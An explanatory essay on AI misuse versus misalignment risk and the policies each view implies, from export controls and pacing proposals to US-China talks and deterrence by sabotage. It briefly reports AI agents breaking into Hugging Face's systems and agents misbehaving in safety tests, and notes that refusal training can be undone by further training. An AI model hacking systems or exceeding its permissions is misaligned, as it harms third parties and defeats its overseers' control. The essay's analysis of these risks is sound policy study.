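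The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* describes how AI could help a state or company become far more powerful than its rivals. AI could improve surveillance and persuasion, and an automated economy could reward centralisation. These advantages would reinforce one another. The overview also warns that efforts to prevent misaligned AI could inadvertently create tools for surveillance and control.

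An elected president could lawfully automate the police, the tax office and the army over ten years, with the legislature's approval at every step and systems that work as specified. A president who then refused to leave office would no longer need many people to cooperate. Ngo's definition of a misaligned coalition covers this president only if gathering so much power was illegitimate, and the president's supporters would deny that it was.

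The result of the user swap depends on how long we wait. If a kinder president replaces a cruel one, the immediate abuses stop, but the machinery remains and a later president may use it cruelly. A country that relies on having good rulers therefore has a structural problem even when its current ruler is good.

Sharing AI more widely would make it harder for one ruler or company to monopolise it, but would also give more people the chance to misuse it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see strong considerations for and against releasing the weights of powerful models, and don't claim to know which are stronger.

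### Why obedience can increase misuse

Our imaginary president's systems are dangerous because they obey. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung extend this point to AGI in general. They argue that nobody can carry out a long, complicated plan with a system that ignores instructions or pursues its own ends. Alignment techniques make systems predictable and useful, which also lets people with terrible aims carry out such plans.

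In 2025, spies using Claude already had to check everything it reported because it was unreliable. A more honest and reliable model would have been better for almost every customer, including the spies.

Hostile people can also use the techniques themselves. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. The method works whatever the people prefer. In a related method, AI feedback replaces much of the human feedback, and its inventors acknowledged that it could make harmful systems easier to train. How far someone can go depends on their access:

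- Anyone who can send a model requests can try to talk it out of its safeguards.
- A customer whom the company allows to train the model further can change its habits.
- Someone with the weights can also alter the patterns inside the network that represent ideas such as honesty.

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests as part of alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that this helps, but they point out that a tiny amount of further training can undo it. They also consider a future system that is capable and independent enough to resist misuse by itself. Such a system would be safer against criminals, but few people want to buy an assistant that may refuse to help them. Many safety researchers also want AI systems to accept correction, so that people can fix a system whose goals turn out to be wrong, but a system that accepts correction from anyone will also accept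 it from someone who has stolen it.

The tradeoff is not logically necessary. A system that took everyone's interests into account would not harm outsiders on its owner's behalf. Developers could also limit a system's goals, for example to finishing one task by tonight, which would give it less reason to seek power than an open-ended goal would. Some partial forms of alignment may be worse than either extreme, because a system could obey well enough to help with one terrible attack and still be too unreliable for anyone to control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that their conclusion about current techniques is speculative. It is most persuasive for techniques that only make a model follow its user's wishes more closely.

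### Dividing harm between two causes

An example with invented figures shows why it is often impossible to say how much harm comes from the user and how much from the AI. The table gives the expected harm from one user over a year, in thousands of dollars:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning user | 2 | 5 |
| Hostile user | 10 | 40 |

Harm rises by 38 between the safest case and the most dangerous one. AI alone adds 3, because a well-meaning user causes 5 with it and 2 without it. Hostility alone adds 8. That accounts for only 11 of the 38. The other 27 appear only when a hostile user has AI:

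40 − 10 − 5 + 2 = 27

A company that sells the AI might assume its product is already in use and calculate that a hostile user adds 35, or 92 percent of the increase. A campaigner against the product might assume hostile people already exist and calculate that the AI adds 30, or 79 percent. Both calculations are correct, but the percentages add up to more than 100 because both include the 27 that arises only when a hostile person has the AI.

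They could agree to split the 27 equally, which would assign 16.5 to the AI and 21.5 to the hostile user. That might be a reasonable way to divide a bill for damages, but it would not show how much each party caused, because removing either party's contribution would prevent the whole 27.

A hostile user might also cause less harm with an AI than without it, for example if the AI refused every criminal request and warned the police.

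The same figures show how the tradeoff between alignment and misuse works. Suppose the developer makes the AI more obedient. Harm from a well-meaning user falls from 5 to 3, because the AI makes fewer unwanted moves, while harm from a hostile user rises from 40 to 46. If *p* is the share of users who are hostile, the change reduces average harm when

2(1 − *p*) > 6*p*

The change is worth making whenever fewer than 25 percent of users are hostile, so almost any company should make it. But suppose more obedience would let a hostile user attempt something catastrophic, raising the expected harm from such a user by 2,000 instead of 6. The change would then be worth making only if fewer than about one user in a thousand were hostile. So even a developer whose users are nearly all honest needs to know how much damage the hostile ones could do.

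## What each view implies for policy

Companies decide how obedient their models are, but governments can decide who may buy AI chips, which models may be sold and whether developers have to slow down. Each of the three views points to different answers to these policy questions, though none settles a policy without further assumptions.

### From premises to policies

If the main danger is what rivals do with AI, a government should study how they plan to use it, since knowing what AI they have access to isn't enough. It should also deny them inputs such as advanced chips, adopt AI faster than they do, and defend the targets they are likely to attack. Adopting AI quickly is wise only if the government's own systems are safe. Denying inputs may not work, because rivals can find ways around the restrictions, as DeepSeek's engineers did.

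On the system-centred view, winning a race brings no safety, because the winner is the first to have the dangerous system. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that building superintelligent AI with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". Even if that is too pessimistic, an agent that escapes from an American laboratory could break into a Chinese hospital's computers, so rivals share an interest in restraint. Each side still needs a way to check that the other is holding back.

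If the capability spreads anyway, denying access only delays the spread, by about half a year for open-weight models. The most important measure is then resilience, which includes updated software, working backups and staff who can run a hospital when its computers fail. People who also want AI treated as a common good favour shared institutions. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that Xi promoted China's proposed world AI organisation in November 2025, while the United States rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies.

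### Safety institutes and developers' thresholds

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also created a team to study criminal misuse. The new name suggests the use-centred view, but the institute kept studying the systems themselves. In 2026 its tests provided some of the best evidence of agents misbehaving without a hostile user.

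Developers combine the two views in their *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a company promises extra safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, has three categories, each with a High and a Critical level:

| Category | A model is Critical if, roughly, it can | Does the harm need a hostile user? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or do the whole job itself | Usually |
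| Cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | No |
| AI self-improvement | Automate AI research fully, or speed it up several times over | No |

Google DeepMind's framework separates misuse from AI research and misalignment. The distinction affects which safeguards make sense. A company can fight misuse by screening requests and banning accounts, but neither measure stops an agent that causes trouble in the company's own tests. Those tests need isolation, monitoring and tight permissions. OpenAI's framework partly reflects this, since it requires safeguards before release at the High level and also during development at the Critical level.

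Cyber capability is often listed under misuse, but it is also a danger from the systems themselves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used the same skills a criminal would. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. It limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. These limits keep the functions from most hostile customers. They do much less to reduce the danger from Astra's own behaviour, because the testers with full access run it with the filters off.

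### Chips and models as controlled goods

American export controls are the clearest application of the use-centred view. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export agency, BIS, issued a rule to close this gap.

According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a US rule requires a supplier to have a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule can cover chips already installed in a data centre,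 and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that it covers training a model on such a company's behalf.

The rule may be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it.

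The US government has also used export controls on models. Fortune (2026) reports that in June it effectively used them to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on security before making the models available again. By August the administration had a voluntary framework for reviewing new models but would not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy can keep attackers from learning what reviewers look for, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how good the reviews are.

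### The dispute over slowing down

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, described four ways developers could hold back together, from a voluntary pause under public pressure to a law that requires them to test for dangerous capabilities and stop if they find them. In 2026 the idea gained support inside AI companies. In June two senior Anthropic staff wrote that a slowdown would require proof that rivals had also slowed, so that nobody could "jump ahead in secret" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July employees of several AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to pace development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of slowing down later and didn't want a pause.

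In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gives two reasons: AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors, and the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's.
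2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones and take the problem of checking compliance seriously.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about misbehaving agents. He now believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. This is a good reply to people who ask how the extra time would be used. His forecast that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet is much less well supported, because he offers no calculation for it.

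One critic, Karpf (2026), agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the race is dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself when Amodei's own company is winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. Another, Frost (2026), argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that Western concerns will not make China and Russia slow down, so restraint by one side would only put that side at a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and officials share this fear.

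A small model with invented figures shows how much of this dispute depends on the chance of losing control. Two countries each decide whether to race or slow down. A country that races alone gains an advantage worth 10, and the other loses 10. If both race, neither expects to gain. A loss of control would cost each of them 1,000, whoever caused it. It can't happen if both slow down, has probability *p* if one races, and is half a percentage point more likely if both do. The table gives the expected result for the first country:

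| Chance of disaster (*p*) | First country | Other country slows | Other country races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | Slows | 0 | −15 |
| 0.5 percent | Races | +5 | −10 |
| 2 percent | Slows | 0 | −30 |
| 2 percent | Races | −10 | −25 |

When *p* is 0.5 percent, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer 0 to −10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each would gain by breaking a promise to slow down even if it trusted the other to keep one. When *p* is 2 percent, a country that is sure the other will slow down is better off slowing down too. The obstacle is then mistrust, which inspection can reduce.

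In both cases, Frost is right that slowing alone is worse than racing if a rival races. But that is not an argument against a slowdown that both sides can verify. Slowing alone would be better, however, if a second racer raised the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which, under some conditions, the leader in an AI race pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. Amodei wants to prevent this by restricting China's access to chips and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. The newspaper objects that the laggard in the model stops sprinting once it fears a catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. The objection is right about what would make the laggard choose to stop, but a chip shortage could still slow it down against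 its will.

Chip controls also make it harder to persuade Beijing that safety is the motive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't stop alone but argues that Amodei never shows how a modest lead in models would turn into domination. If a modest lead wouldn't do that, the advantage in the table is smaller than 10 and slowing down gives up less.

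Checking compliance is probably the hardest part. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests left out underground ones because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance. According to The New Indian Express, a data centre training a more powerful model looks much the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, but China and the United States would each have to let in evaluators the other trusted.

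President Trump rejected slowing AI development, telling reporters on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Three days later, he and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred name for AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary, has no legal force and sets no limit on the speed of development.

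In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He instead proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit both AI's role in improving itself and the general pace of progress. He says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that evaluators get less access than the companies promised, because the companies have intellectual property to hide. If so, Karpf's worry still applies, since outsiders can't properly check a company if they see only what it selects.

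A law would also have to define what it limits. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a maximum level of risk, as judged by outside assessors, such as less than 1 percent existential risk a month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a risk of about 11 percent (1 − 0.99¹²), which few people would accept from any other industry. A much lower limit would be easier to defend, but no assessor can yet tell a monthly risk of 0.01 percent from one of 1 percent.

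### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments began discussing these dangers before the 2026 incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally regard American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". Even so, the two countries agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Talks lapsed under Trump until the debut of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

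In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' official texts, neither of which requires anyone to slow AI development. The texts are nearly identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI.

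Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on which to share. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks. The channel should work better for accidents, because a government that has ordered an attack has a strong reason to lie about it. But an accident report is useful only if it arrives in time, and OpenAI took more than a week to link the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

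On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says only that AI should remain under human control.

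The chip rule came out in the same week as the summit. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed it, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures. Washington was following the use-centred view on chips and the system-centred view on accidents. The two policies can coexist, as arms control and military rivalry did during the Cold War, but each new restriction gives Beijing another reason to suspect a trap.

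### Threatening a rival's project

If governments can't agree to slow AI development, they might use threats to restrain each other. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), under the name *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. A state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin by spying and secretly spoiling training runs, then launch open cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, bomb data centres. The three think great powers are already in roughly this position, because none would let another build a system that could give it dominance.

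Their argument joins the two sides of the dispute about where the danger lies. A rival's project threatens other states as a weapon if its owner keeps control, and as a runaway system if the owner doesn't. A government therefore gains from sabotage when

*r*(*dD* + *eE*) > *S*

The chance that the rival's project gives it dominance is *d*, and the harm from that would be *D*. The chance that the system escapes control is *e*, and the harm from that would be *E*. Sabotage removes a share *r* of the total risk and has a downside *S*, which includes any retaliation. It is worthwhile if *r*(*dD* + *eE*) is greater than *S*. Suppose *dD* is 20, *eE* is 50, *r* is one half and *S* is 30. Sabotage is then worthwhile, because it removes a risk of 35. The risk of dominance alone would justify sabotage only if *S* were below 10, and the risk of escape alone only if *S* were below 25. A rival with obviously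 peaceful intentions removes the risk of dominance, but it must also show that it can control its system.

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, doubts that states can deter the development of superintelligent AI. A state making a deterrent threat has to specify clearly what will trigger it, but nobody knows exactly what superintelligent AI would look like or which signs would show that a rival was close. The deterrence proposal also treats development as a line that a state either has or hasn't crossed, and assumes that whoever builds the system can promptly put it to military use. And if everyone believes the prize is enormous, there may be no punishment large enough to deter them.

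Lonergan's point about triggers is the most damaging. DeepSeek's progress was public for months and still surprised Washington, and a secret project would be harder to follow. Her point about the prize is weaker, since sabotage can delay a project even if it doesn't frighten anyone into stopping. She concedes that credible threats to chips, power supplies and data centres might influence a rival. She thinks deterring particular uses of military AI is more feasible, because a state can describe a forbidden attack more easily than a forbidden level of intelligence.

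Deterrence also requires a state to believe that it will be left alone if it complies, which is hard when its rival is already inside its data centres preparing for sabotage. Accidents would make this worse. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese AI company instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might well have mistaken the intrusion for the start of an American sabotage campaign. A working incident channel would be especially valuable under this kind of deterrence.

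### Measures for people who disagree

Some measures are worth taking whichever view is right. Protecting model weights keeps them from spies and criminals and makes it harder for a misaligned agent to copy a model out of the company. Even someone who favours open release should prefer that a developer publish a model after testing it rather than have one thief obtain it in secret.

Incident reporting helps investigators recognise a hostile group's methods when the group moves to another company's model. It also warns other developers about faults that their own systems may share. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would add regular public risk reports and a published review by an independent evaluator. Attackers can learn from public reports which weaknesses to try, so some details should go only to regulators and the companies affected until someone has fixed the problem.

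Stronger cyber defence is useful on either view, because a criminal, a spy or a stray AI agent could exploit the same flaw in a hospital's software. According to EY, a June executive order required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to find and check software flaws and coordinate repairs. Rai reports in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* that in August leading AI companies and dozens of other organisations warned in an open letter that there might be only months left to strengthen defences. Defenders need capable models to do this, so restricting access too tightly can leave hospitals worse protected.

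Other measures help with one danger and add to another:

| Measure | Why it could help | Why it could hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | A lead gives a country time to defend itself and deter hostile uses | It leaves less time for testing and brings dangerous systems sooner |
| Open release | It prevents a few companies or states from controlling AI, and lets more people study it | Nobody can ban a hostile user or recall a faulty model |
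| Unilateral restraint | It reduces accidents in the country that slows down and may show rivals that it is serious | A hostile rival may catch up or take the lead |

The case for open release depends partly on which danger one fears most. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". On the system-centred view, release helps by letting more researchers look for faults, but it also adds risk because more people run agents that have them.

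How far a country or company falls behind by holding back alone depends on what it stops doing. Stopping all training for a year could erase a leader's whole lead. Keeping a few hazardous tests switched off until someone understands a break-in delays work by days or weeks, and a rival is unlikely to overtake the leader in that time.
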